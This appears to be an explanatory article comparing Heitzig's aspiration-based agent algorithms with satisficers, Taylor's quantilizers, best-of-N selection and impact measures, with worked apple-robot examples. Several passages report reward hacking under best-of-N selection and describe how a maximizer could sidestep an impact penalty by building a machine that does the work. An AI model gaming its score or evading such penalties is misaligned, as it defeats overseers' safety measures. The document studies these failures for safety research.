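# Jobst Heitzig's aspiration-based agents compared with satisficers, quantilizers and impact measures

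## How an aspiration-based agent chooses its actions

An aspiration-based agent is an AI agent whose goal is a constraint, called its aspiration, such as bringing home about 20 apples or keeping global warming between zero and two degrees. Textbook theory more often starts from a maximizer, which takes the action with the highest predicted value of some objective function. Aspiration-based agents are a recent kind of mild (or soft) optimization, a term for designs that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Older kinds include satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s (accept any option that reaches a set level), and the quantilizers that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 (choose at random among the better-scoring options). Impact measures serve a similar purpose by quantifying how much an action changes the world or the agent's power over it, so that designers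 can penalize that impact.

Jobst Heitzig, the mathematician behind the aspiration-based design, has worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) since 2010 and, according to PIK's *Dr. Jobst Heitzig* (2026), leads its working group on behavioural game theory and interacting agents. His project SatisfIA began in 2023 with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* came out of that phase. The team ran into problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with the policies it wanted to study, so by 2024 it had moved to planning, where the agent already has a model of the world and only has to decide what to do. PIK's undated page *The SatisfIA project* mentions about 15 part-time volunteers and a search for funding. The team's series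 of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, is still labelled "ongoing", but Heitzig's author page, *Jobst Heitzig*, dates the last post to July 2024. A correction to the project's main paper followed in February 2025. It is unclear how active the team is now. Its members describe the work as exploratory, with no clear conclusions yet.

### Why Heitzig avoids maximization

In *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024), Heitzig argues that no powerful agent should optimize for any objective. Powerful agents that optimize for something not almost perfectly aligned with human welfare can produce very bad states of the world, and he thinks nobody can define welfare precisely enough, since welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree. By optimizing, he means starting with a function and then searching for its maximum. He thinks that giving this up is necessary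 for safety but far from sufficient.

Much here depends on the claim that an almost-right objective does serious harm when an agent optimizes it hard. In practice, objectives are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want, as test scores are for education. In his 2026 paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth works out when maximizing a proxy backfires, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, true utility depends on all of the world's features, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower a missing feature a little, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts, and score higher.

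In Neth's example, the two features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, true utility is *x* + *y*, and resources limit the world to states with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. If the world starts at *x* = *y* = 3, with utility 6, an optimizer that counts only happiness drives beauty to zero and lowers utility to about 4.25. If the world starts at *x* = *y* = 2, the same optimizer reaches the same state, which is slightly better than the initial utility of 4, so proxy optimization can help even in this model. Neth's condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. He finds this plausible for the real world, but his result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm would occur.

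vojtakovarik objects in *vojtakovarik's shortform* that the model assumes more of any desirable feature always takes more resources, which "almost never holds". The proof does depend on this, because reducing an omitted feature must always free up resources. If beauty takes no resources, for example, a happiness maximizer gains nothing by destroying it.

SatisfIA's own simulations also had mixed results. In *[Aspiration-based designs] A. Damages from misaligned optimization*, the post of July 2024, an agent divides a household's budget among several goods with only noisy estimates of how much the household values each. The household's true utility is Σ *c*ⱼ log *x*ⱼ, where *x*ⱼ is the amount of good *j* and *c*ⱼ its value. The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its value. An agent that trusts bad estimates spends in the wrong proportions, and if it forgets a valued good,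 the loss has no limit. The team also drew many random budgets and ranked them by estimated and by true utility. With moderate errors (σ = 1, so that estimates are typically off by a factor of up to about 2.7), a higher estimated rank meant higher true utility on average, even among the top-ranked budgets. With σ = 3, a typical factor of up to 20, average true utility rose until about rank 950 and then dropped sharply over the top 50. In that setting, an agent does better by always taking the budget at the 95th percentile than by taking the apparent best.

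In a second model in the same post, the agent infers a human's utility function from a slightly noisy ranking of 20 example states. In about a quarter of 100 simulations, the state with the highest estimated utility was actually among the worst fifth, and in another quarter it was among the best tenth. A random pick would be among the worst fifth 20 percent of the time, and with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

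Heitzig proposes giving the agent a goal that doesn't involve a maximum. A less radical approach is to maximize a proxy and stop while that still works well. Neth discusses this as "chill optimization" and warns that people often can't tell whether things are getting better or worse. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on how the gap between the proxy and the true goal behaves at the extremes. Knowing that would require a formal statement of the true goal, and the proxy was needed because there was no such statement. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early to leave a safety margin.

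The SatisfIA team turns this into working hypotheses, which it asks readers to assume for the sake of argument. One is that a powerful agent must not maximize any function of the state or trajectory of the world. It may still optimize functions of its own policy, such as how random its behaviour is. Another is that people must hard-code the decision algorithm, so that its properties are known beforehand and ideally provable. The agent can learn about the world but can't learn how to choose, which rules out a single large neural network that maps observations straight to actions. The team also supposes that there are useful general safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the environment, that measure risk without a detailed account of human values. Many plans usually satisfy an aspiration, so these criteria can help the agent choose among them.

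### The task and what is feasible

Heitzig's team models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Instead of the usual reward, each step has an associated change in an evaluation metric, a task-relevant quantity such as apples in stock, global mean temperature or a client's body mass. The team does not assume that more of this quantity is better. The sum of these changes over one task is the Total. The agent tries to make the expected Total equal to the aspiration, whereas a satisficer would also accept more.

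Before acting, the agent works out what it could achieve. For every state *s* it computes the highest and the lowest expected Total that any policy could still reach from there, and these two numbers bound the state's feasibility interval. Every action has an interval too. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task, where nothing remains to collect:

- the upper end for an action is the average, over possible next states, of the change in the metric plus the next state's upper end;
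- the upper end for a state is the largest upper end among its actions.

The agent calculates the lower ends in the same way, with "smallest" in place of "largest". It therefore calculates how well a maximizer would do, but uses the result as the upper end of a scale.

A policy that meets an aspiration exists exactly when the aspiration lies inside the starting state's interval. No policy can exceed the maximum or fall below the minimum, and an agent can meet any aspiration between them by tossing a suitably weighted coin once, then either maximizing or minimizing for the whole task. This method can be dangerous, since an agent using it to restore the pre-industrial climate might gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect whose average temperature matches the target. Heitzig's team therefore wants an algorithm with the same guarantee that can meet the aspiration through intermediate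 actions.

### Algorithm 1

The agent carries its aspiration along and adjusts it as events unfold. In a state with current aspiration *E*, it goes through these steps:

1. For each available action, set an action-aspiration by clipping *E* to the action's feasibility interval. If *E* lies inside the interval, it stays as it is; otherwise the agent takes the nearest endpoint.
2. Pick an under-achieving action, whose action-aspiration *E*⁻ is at most *E*, and an over-achieving action, whose action-aspiration *E*⁺ is at least *E*.
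3. Take the over-achieving action with probability *p* = (*E* − *E*⁻) / (*E*⁺ − *E*⁻), and the under-achieving one otherwise. If the two action-aspirations are equal, any probability will do.
4. Observe the new state. Note how far up its interval the action-aspiration sat, as a fraction λ, and set the new aspiration the same fraction of the way up the new state's interval. Then start again.

The team's example is a household robot that goes shopping for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market (which always works), or take the bus, which gets there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home empty-handed. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, so the market's interval runs from 3 to 6. Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples.

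| Action at home | Feasibility interval | Action-aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay | 0 to 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot picks "stay" as the under-achieving action and "walk" as the over-achieving one. Then it walks with probability *p* = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6. If it walks, it arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack to meet it. On average it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

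If the bus is the over-achieving action, its action-aspiration already equals 2.5, so *p* = 1 and the robot takes the bus for certain. The value 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the bus's interval, so λ = 1/4. If the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. There it buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. If the bus is late, the task is over and the aspiration is zero. The average again matches the original aspiration, since 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

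Both plans bring the household the same number of apples on average. With "walk or stay" it gets three apples five times out of six and otherwise none. With the bus it gets nothing a third of the time, three apples half of the time and six apples one time in six. The bus plan's results vary more, even though its first step involves no dice. This may not matter for a weekly errand, since surpluses and shortages even out over many weeks, but it could matter a great deal for a task that happens only once.

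Step 2 leaves open which two actions to choose, so safety criteria can guide that choice. Clipping keeps the Total from varying too much, but an agent whose aspiration lands on an endpoint has to minimize or maximize from then on.

### The guarantee

The team proved that Algorithm 1 makes the expected Total exactly equal to the initial aspiration, under three conditions. The world model must predict the transition probabilities correctly, the aspiration must lie in the starting state's feasibility interval, and the task must be finite and without cycles, so that the agent never returns to an earlier state. (Time can be part of the state, so coming back to the same place an hour later doesn't count as a cycle.)

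The proof works backwards from the end. Assume that the agent meets its aspiration from every later state. It then also meets its aspiration from the current state, for two reasons. First, the formula for *p* makes the average of the two action-aspirations equal to *E*. Second, the aspirations for an action's possible next states average to that action's aspiration, because the agent applies the same fraction λ whichever state comes next. In the bus example, the possible next states have lower ends 3 and 0, which average to 2, and upper ends 6 and 0, which average to 4, so the averages match the ends of the bus's own interval. A quarter of the way up each next state's interval therefore averages to a quarter of the way up the bus's interval, which is 2.5. The agent doesn't have to subtract the apples it has already collected, since each new interval covers only what is still to come.

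This is a strong result about an average, but it depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the bus actually reached the market half of the time, the same robot would bring home 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.875 apples on average, and it could not tell from a single trip that its model was wrong.

### Aspiration intervals

Requiring a policy to hit an expected value exactly is still rather restrictive. If all possible policies are points in a space with many dimensions, usually only one or a handful of them maximize a given function. The policies that hit an exact target form a much larger set, but it has one dimension fewer than the whole space, like a sheet of paper in a room. If the target is a range, the acceptable policies fill a solid region. The team prefers a range because very precise policies may be dangerous in unforeseen ways, and some leeway does no harm in most real tasks.

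Algorithm 2 handles aspirations that are intervals rather than single values. For each action, the agent finds the interval closest to its current aspiration interval that fits inside the action's feasibility interval and is no wider than the current one. It then chooses at random between an under-achieving and an over-achieving action, with probabilities set so that the midpoints of their intervals average to the midpoint of the current aspiration interval. After each outcome, it rescales both endpoints the way Algorithm 1 rescales its single value.

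For example, the apple robot may have an aspiration of 2 to 3 apples. Walking gets the interval 3 to 4 and staying at home gets 0 to 0, with midpoints of 3.5 and 0. To match the aspiration's midpoint of 2.5, the robot walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. The mixture of the two intervals then runs from about 2.14 to 2.86, which is inside the range of 2 to 3. The rule against widening ensures this in general, because a mixture with the right midpoint and no more than the original width must stay within the original range. Under the same assumptions as before, with the whole aspiration interval feasible at the start, the expected Total falls within the range.

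### Several metrics at once

*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketched how to extend the method to tasks with several metrics in April 2024. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), with Heitzig as a co-author, developed the extension in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The aspiration becomes a convex set, a region without dents or holes, in a space with one dimension per metric. Their example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. The set contains the acceptable trade-offs, and the agent never adds the metrics into a single score.

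The shape of the feasible region makes this harder. With one metric the region is an interval, with two it is a polygon that may have a great many corners, and with more it becomes more complex still. Dima and colleagues avoid computing it. They choose one more reference policy than there are metrics and use the simplex spanned by the policies' expected results, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Every point in the simplex is feasible, since the agent could reach it by mixing the reference policies. Suitable reference policies exist for any feasible goal.

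At each step the agent freely picks one candidate from the available actions, plus one in the direction of each corner of the simplex. For each candidate, it moves a copy of its aspiration set towards that candidate's own simplex and shrinks the copy until it fits. It then gives the freely chosen action the highest probability it can, using the other candidates to keep the average of the copies inside the original set. After it acts and sees the outcome, it shifts the set for the action it took into the new state's simplex and shrinks it again if necessary. The expected Totals end up in the aspiration set if the model is correct, the task is finite and has no cycles, and the simplices aren't flat. In a demonstration on a five-by-five grid with two metrics, the set shrank smoothly over ten moves to a single point inside the initial set.

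If there are *d* metrics and the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time proportional to at most *d*⁴ times the number of actions, and updating the aspiration afterwards takes *d*³, each multiplied by a factor for numerical precision. Neither time grows with the number of states, but the preparation time does, because evaluating a reference policy takes one pass through every possible combination of state, action and next state. That is fast for a planning algorithm, but a realistic world has far too many states to list. Dima and colleagues suggest that learned estimates could replace the exact values, and mention preliminary experiments with a single metric in which this looked viable.

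Heitzig and his coauthors have not proved how long the search for good reference policies takes. They conjecture that the number of attempts grows in proportion to *d*, and tested this on random tree-shaped tasks with ten steps, two actions per state and about a million possible endings. In 1,000 simulations for each *d* from 1 to 8, the average number of attempts stayed below 2*d* + 1.

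## Satisficing and quantilizing compared with an exact target

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows every option, assigns values and probabilities to all outcomes and computes the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, such computations in complex situations.

Simon's alternative is to search for an option that meets an aspiration level. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon argued that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller takes the first satisfactory one, even though a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Searching this way also saves a lot of work. In two chess positions that Simon tried, eight moves by each player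 allowed about 10²⁴ continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a clearly good line instead of the best one.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falls when they prove scarce, so some option will probably meet it eventually. In 1956 Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimize.

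Heitzig's agent also has an aspiration, but the aspiration doesn't save any computation. The agent needs a complete model of its task and finishes the whole calculation before its first step. It could maximize, and avoids doing so only for safety. In an appendix, Simon does a similar calculation for a seller, working backwards from the last day to find the best acceptance price for each day, much as Heitzig's agent calculates its feasibility intervals. But Simon remarks that the seller would need virtually complete information about future offers, and that real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

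Simon's work supports Heitzig's design less than the shared vocabulary suggests. In *Satisficing* (2022), Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs reviewed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing can beat more complex strategies when nobody can determine the best action, because the possible outcomes are unforeseeable or the problem is too large to compute. When the decision-maker knows the options, outcomes and probabilities, satisficing typically does worse than optimizing. Heitzig's agent has all of this information about its task, so the reason for it not to maximize has to be the danger that its objective is wrong.

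Simon's rule for adjusting the level could also cause trouble in a powerful AI, which would easily find satisfactory options, keep raising its standard and perhaps end up close to the maximum. The apple robot's aspiration can also rise, from 2.5 to 3.75 when the bus reaches the market, but only to make up for the times when the bus is late.

### "At least" and "exactly"

Heitzig stresses that satisficing and meeting an exact target are different goals. A satisficing apple robot that needs at least 2.5 apples can walk to the market and buy two packs, which is also what a maximizer would do. If the expected Total has to equal 2.5, that plan misses the target by 3.5 apples.

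The order in which a satisficer examines its options can thus affect whether it maximizes. Simon had no theory of that order for cases such as chess, where the player decides what to consider first.

An exact target prevents the agent from overshooting on the evaluation metric, but it doesn't rule out drastic ways of hitting the target. An agent that must make exactly a trillion paperclips could clash with people as badly as one that must make at least a trillion. Heitzig accepts this and thinks the system needs another feature that makes it reject such tasks.

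The two kinds of goal overlap when the aspiration is an interval. If the interval reaches up to the highest feasible value, Dima and colleagues note, the agent starts out as a satisficer, but their algorithm can later make its goal stricter. Suppose the apple robot wants at least 2 apples, so its aspiration runs from 2 to 6. If it takes the bus, the aspiration shrinks to the bus's feasibility interval, 2 to 4. At the market, where the feasibility interval is 3 to 6, the robot moves its aspiration to the middle of that interval without widening it, which gives 3.5 to 5.5. Buying two packs for certain would now overshoot, so the robot has to randomize between one pack and two.

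This can happen when the new state's feasibility interval is wider than the interval of the action that led there. It doesn't happen if the robot walks, because walking has the same interval as the market, and the robot is free to buy two packs when it arrives. It also doesn't happen under Algorithm 2, because that algorithm stretches both endpoints, turning the bus's 2 to 4 into 3 to 6. To be sure that the agent won't maximize, a user should therefore set an upper limit below the maximum from the start.

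### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to limit harms that an agent's designers had failed to describe. It needs a utility function for ranking actions, a fraction *q* between 0 and 1, and a base distribution γ, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. The agent selects the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share *q* of the base distribution, then draws one of them at random, in proportion to γ.

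An action *a* above the cutoff therefore has probability *P*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q*, and an action below it has probability 0. An action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. With *q* = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer among the actions that the base distribution includes.

Taylor's main result follows almost directly. No action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

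Σ *P*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. Suppose that people doing a certain job cause a disaster one time in 1,000. With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer based on their behaviour causes a disaster at most one time in 100. The risk gets that high only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top tenth. With *q* = 0.001, the upper limit on the probability of disaster is 1, so the limit provides no protection.

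The inequality holds even if nobody knows what *c* is. The ranking doesn't have to be accurate either, because the inequality holds whichever tenth of the distribution the agent draws from. In contrast, Heitzig's guarantee fails if the world model is wrong.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor also showed quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this limit on harm. If an agent made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, and all the harm lay in that action, the agent would break the limit. The best it can do is what a quantilizer does, which is to give the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

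*When to use quantilization* examines the assumption that hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not much better. Under that assumption, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If hidden losses have an upper limit, taking the best-scoring action also has a guarantee. If hidden effects can be enormous in both directions, only pure imitation is safe.

To see why, suppose that half of people's ordinary actions do hidden good worth 10 and the other half do hidden harm worth 10, so people break even on average. A quantilizer's top tenth might contain only harmful actions, in which case the quantilizer loses 10 every time. Taylor's inequality still holds, but it compares only the quantilizer's harm with people's harm and leaves out the good that people do. According to the post, this case is a fitting model for fully general, autonomous AI. The post leaves open whether Taylor's assumption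 holds for some useful narrower tasks.

### Many steps in a row

An agent that acts repeatedly can quantilize whole plans or each step separately, and the risks may be very different. Suppose a disaster requires three fatal moves in a row, and people make the fatal move one time in ten at each step, independently, so they cause the disaster one time in 1,000. An agent that quantilizes whole plans with *q* = 0.1 causes it at most one time in 100. If the agent instead quantilizes each step with *q* = 0.1, and the fatal moves are the top-ranked tenth every time, disaster is certain. Over *n* steps, the maximum probability of disaster rises from 1/*q* to (1/*q*)ⁿ times the base rate.

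If the harms of the individual steps add up, the factor stays at 1/*q*. Taylor warns against assuming that they do. In her example, an AI buys or sells a single share every minute, while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. People deciding by coin toss would make any given trade half the time, so no single trade looks unusual, but a particular sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI.

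### Heitzig's two objections

Heitzig objects that quantilizing might be computationally intractable in complex environments with many steps, unless the agent can do it one step at a time. The agent he has in mind picks a policy at random from all those whose expected Total is high enough. Even small tasks have a huge number of policies, and the three fatal moves show what can go wrong with a stepwise version.

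An agent that can simulate the base distribution can approximate quantilizing without listing all policies. For *q* = 0.1, it can generate 100 complete plans, score them and pick one of the top ten at random. The number of plans it needs grows with 1/*q*, not with the number of possible plans. If the hidden harm is a sum of penalties for the states visited, an exact method can find the policy with the best guarantee. It runs in polynomial time in a finite Markov decision process that gives less weight to later steps, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. Realistic worlds have too many states for this exact method and for Heitzig's planning algorithm.

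He also objects that unsafe ways to reach the goal may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them. This is a good argument against drawing uniformly. If 1,000 policies reach the goal and 300 of them are dangerous, a uniform draw picks a dangerous one 30 percent of the time. But Taylor's bound depends on how often the base distribution picks a dangerous policy. If that distribution matches human behavior and people pick a dangerous policy one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100, however many dangerous policies there are.

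The objection applies again when the goal is ambitious. Suppose that ordinary human behaviour reaches the goal only one time in 1,000. To reach it reliably, a quantilizer needs *q* = 0.001 or less, and with the same rate of dangerous choices, the bound no longer rules anything out. Quite possibly, most of the rare successes are dangerous. A base distribution may also be hard to obtain for a task that people have never done, and MIRI stresses that the method depends strongly on this distribution.

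Heitzig, Dima and their coauthors call random choice among adequate actions a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Heitzig's objection implies that this may not be enough, so he adds safety criteria. One candidate is closeness to a default policy learned from people, which would reintroduce something like Taylor's base distribution.

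Neither design currently guarantees both an exact expected Total and a limit on every kind of harm. Heitzig's agent achieves a chosen expected Total, but the theorem doesn't limit harm that the evaluation metric leaves out. Taylor's quantilizer limits harm of any kind relative to the base distribution, but it may fall well short of a target or far exceed it.

### Which goals the agents can have

Dima and colleagues argue that quantilizers' goals are too restricted for many applications because they depend on a single real-valued function. They make the same criticism of decision transformers, neural networks that learn from recorded behaviour to choose actions leading to a requested return. Like Heitzig's simplest agent, a decision transformer tries to make an expected value equal a target. Active inference agents can have a much wider range of goals because they aim for a whole probability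 distribution of observations. Dima and colleagues consider this range too wide for studying many aspects of aspiration-based decisions, and present their convex aspiration sets as a middle way.

This criticism of quantilizers is only partly convincing. Taylor's utility function can be any function, including one that is 1 for plans whose expected results lie in the aspiration set and 0 for all other plans. In the team's fruit-buying example, suppose that 40 percent of the plans people would choose meet the goal. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.4 or less would then always draw an acceptable plan, with each acceptable plan drawn in proportion to how often people choose it. Its expected harm would be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times that of people choosing for themselves.

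This would be an aspiration-based agent with Taylor's protection against unforeseen harm. It would still need a way to evaluate whole plans, and it would no longer meet the goal reliably if people rarely met it. With *q* = 0.4 and a human success rate of 4 percent, it would succeed only one time in ten.

### Staying close to a base model

Best-of-*N* sampling, a common method in language models, is closely related to quantilizing. A reference model generates *N* responses, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The chance of returning any particular response is at most *N* times its chance in a single sample, so *N* plays the role of 1/*q* in Taylor's bound. A large *N*, like a small *q*, can reduce true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which true quality rises with stronger selection up to a threshold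 and then falls, and proposes methods that balance the score against closeness to the reference model.

Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a modified best-of-*N* can avoid this decline. They measure performance by how often people or another judge would prefer the chosen response to one from the reference model. Their method penalizes a policy for any probability it gives a response beyond *M* times the reference model's probability for that response. The penalty is zero exactly when no response is more than *M* times as likely as under the reference model, which is Taylor's condition with *M* = 1/*q*. With a suitable setting, performance doesn't fall as *N* grows if the scoring model is fairly accurate at comparing typical responses.

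The more common penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is an average over responses. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites an argument by Huang and colleagues that it can be too weak to reliably prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing better. Suppose a model gives a 1 percent chance to a response that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference model, and otherwise hardly differs from the reference model. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, even though the response has become ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can have a divergence of 2.3, but it never makes any response more than ten times as likely.

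Robot experiments give some idea of how much softer selection helps in practice. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking …*, had a robot-control model propose 75 short action sequences at a time and scored them with a deliberately flawed simulator. They compared choosing the top-scoring proposal with choosing one at random, favouring high scores. Like quantilizing, the random choice avoids relying on a single top score, though it is a different method. The results below are for a simulator in which the robot's arm responds too weakly to commands, with 600 simulated runs per method.

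| Method | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Highest score of 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Random choice favouring high scores | 53.0% | 5.2% |

On average, even picking the top-scoring proposal was better than no selection, though it did serious harm in some tasks. When the robot had to place a banana, picking the top score led it to break a safety rule in 40 percent of runs with 5 proposals and in 80 percent with 50. The gain from softer selection is modest, and some of it may be chance, since the table shows the best of the four degrees of softness the team tried. The gain was smaller when the simulator's predictions of object positions had random errors.

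Khattar and colleagues also tested a safety filter, which is closer to Heitzig's use of safety criteria. The filter chose the proposal with the best task score among those the simulator predicted to be safe. With the same random position errors, it chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had 5 proposals and in 161 when it had 75. With more proposals to search, it more often found an unsafe one that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe. Safety criteria that an agent computes from its own world model could fail in the same way, especially if the agent searches many plans for the best safety score.

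## Impact measures as a way to choose among acceptable plans

Researchers designed most impact measures for maximizers. The agent still looks for the highest score, but its designers first subtract a penalty for side effects. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a well-known version, attainable utility preservation, in 2020. It treats a side effect as a change in what the agent could achieve. The designers pick some auxiliary reward functions *R*ᵢ, which may be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each of them, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total (discounted) reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only *R*ᵢ. With ∅ for doing nothing, *R* for the task reward and *w* for the weight of the penalty, the agent maximizes

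*R*(*s*, *a*) − *w* · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them, which discourages the agent from gathering power. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under some baseline. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's 2017 proposal for low-impact AI penalizes an agent for differences between the world in which people switch it on and the world in which they don't.

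The penalty weight *w* is hard to choose. Suppose a robot earns 1 for taking a shortcut that breaks a vase, 0.9 for a detour and 0 for staying put, and that the unweighted penalties are 0.3, 0.05 and 0. With *w* = 0.1 the robot breaks the vase, with *w* = 1 it takes the detour, and with *w* = 20 it stays put. Any weight between 0.4 and 18 leads to the detour, but the designers would have to know that in advance, and the range changes if they measure the task reward in different units.

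The choice of baseline also causes problems. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop people from changing anything. An agent that compares it with a world in which it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt to earn a reward, then put it back because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner's comparison with doing nothing at the current step avoids this, but doing nothing can also be harmful. If the agent is driving around a bend, doing nothing would cause a crash, so it may receive a large penalty for steering.

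Finally, a maximizer has an incentive to find actions that have large effects but a low penalty. Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a machine that does the work and keeps the agent's own abilities unchanged. Turner's penalty depends only on the agent's own abilities, so it could stay small.

### Safety without an exchange rate

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* points out in its glossary that an aspiration-based agent can instead use the same measures as safety criteria. They help the agent pick the under-achieving and over-achieving actions in step 2 of Algorithm 1. Whichever pair it picks, the probability *p* makes the expected Total equal the aspiration. Putting more emphasis on safety therefore doesn't make the agent do worse at the task, and nobody has to set *w*.

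This solves the problem of choosing a weight but not that of choosing a baseline. One of the team's candidate criteria is the expected distance between the final state and the initial state, which could favour plans that stop other people from changing things. The criteria also can't rule out a task, so if every way of meeting the aspiration is dangerous, the agent still picks one.

An agent has more acceptable policies to choose from when its goal is an interval rather than an exact target. A policy drawn uniformly at random has a positive chance of meeting an interval goal, but would almost never meet an exact one.

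If a robot can pick one apple on each of two days, its policy consists of two probabilities, one per day, and all its possible policies form a square. The expected Total, here the expected number of apples picked, is highest at one corner, where the robot picks on both days. The policies with an expected Total of exactly 1 form a diagonal of the square, and those with an expected Total from 0.9 to 1.1 form a strip with 19 percent of the area.

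An ambitious range leaves much less of the square, only 0.5 percent if the robot must average between 1.9 and 2 apples. Some maximizers also have a choice. For instance, a robot that only maximizes its chance of getting at least one apple can do so by picking for certain on either day. A large set of acceptable policies helps only if it contains safe ones and the agent has a criterion for finding them.

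### Fourteen apples in seven days

The team tried some very simple criteria on a task where the agent has a week to come home with fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six.

The first criterion was meant to keep the agent out of situations where it has to take extreme actions. It measures how far the action-aspiration lies from the middle of the action's feasibility interval. On the first day, harvesting *a* apples leaves Totals from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36 within reach, so the middle is *a*. Every action keeps the target of 14 within reach, and harvesting six brings the middle closest to it. The agent harvests six, then six again, then two, and harvests nothing on the other four days.

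The team then had the agent minimize the size of each day's change instead. It did nothing for four days, because it could still meet the target of 14 apples later. On the fifth day it had to harvest two to keep the target achievable, and on each of the last two days it had to harvest six. Adding the two criteria together gave a smoother plan that still began with the maximum harvest.

None of these rules selects the obvious moderate plan of two apples a day. The last column of the table shows the sum of the squared daily harvests, a simple measure of how extreme a whole week is.

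| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples per day | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the aspiration from the middle | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Size of the day's change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Both added together | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day | 58 |
| (Steady plan, for comparison) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

Heitzig's team says the criteria fail mainly because they look only one step ahead and don't anticipate later actions. The apple example supports this explanation, since an agent that minimized the sum of squares over the whole week would harvest two apples a day, while the second rule, which minimizes the same quantity one day at a time, does not.

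### Two criteria that look ahead

Dima and colleagues describe criteria that take the rest of the task into account. Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it wanted to, or if it malfunctioned. The measure is the Shannon entropy of the future course of events, which is higher when more courses are possible and when their probabilities are more even. The agent computes the highest entropy that any policy could cause, working backwards from the end of the task, where *H* = 0:

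- for an action, *H*(*s*, *a*) is the average over possible next states *s*′ of −log *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + *H*(*s*′);
- for a state, *H*(*s*) = log Σₐ exp *H*(*s*, *a*).

Suppose a robot can enter a room with two switches or a room with eight, and can flip one switch before the task ends. If nothing happens by chance, the rooms have potentials of log 2 and log 8. The starting point has a potential of log 10, because ten futures are possible from there. A robot guided by this criterion would favour the room with two switches.

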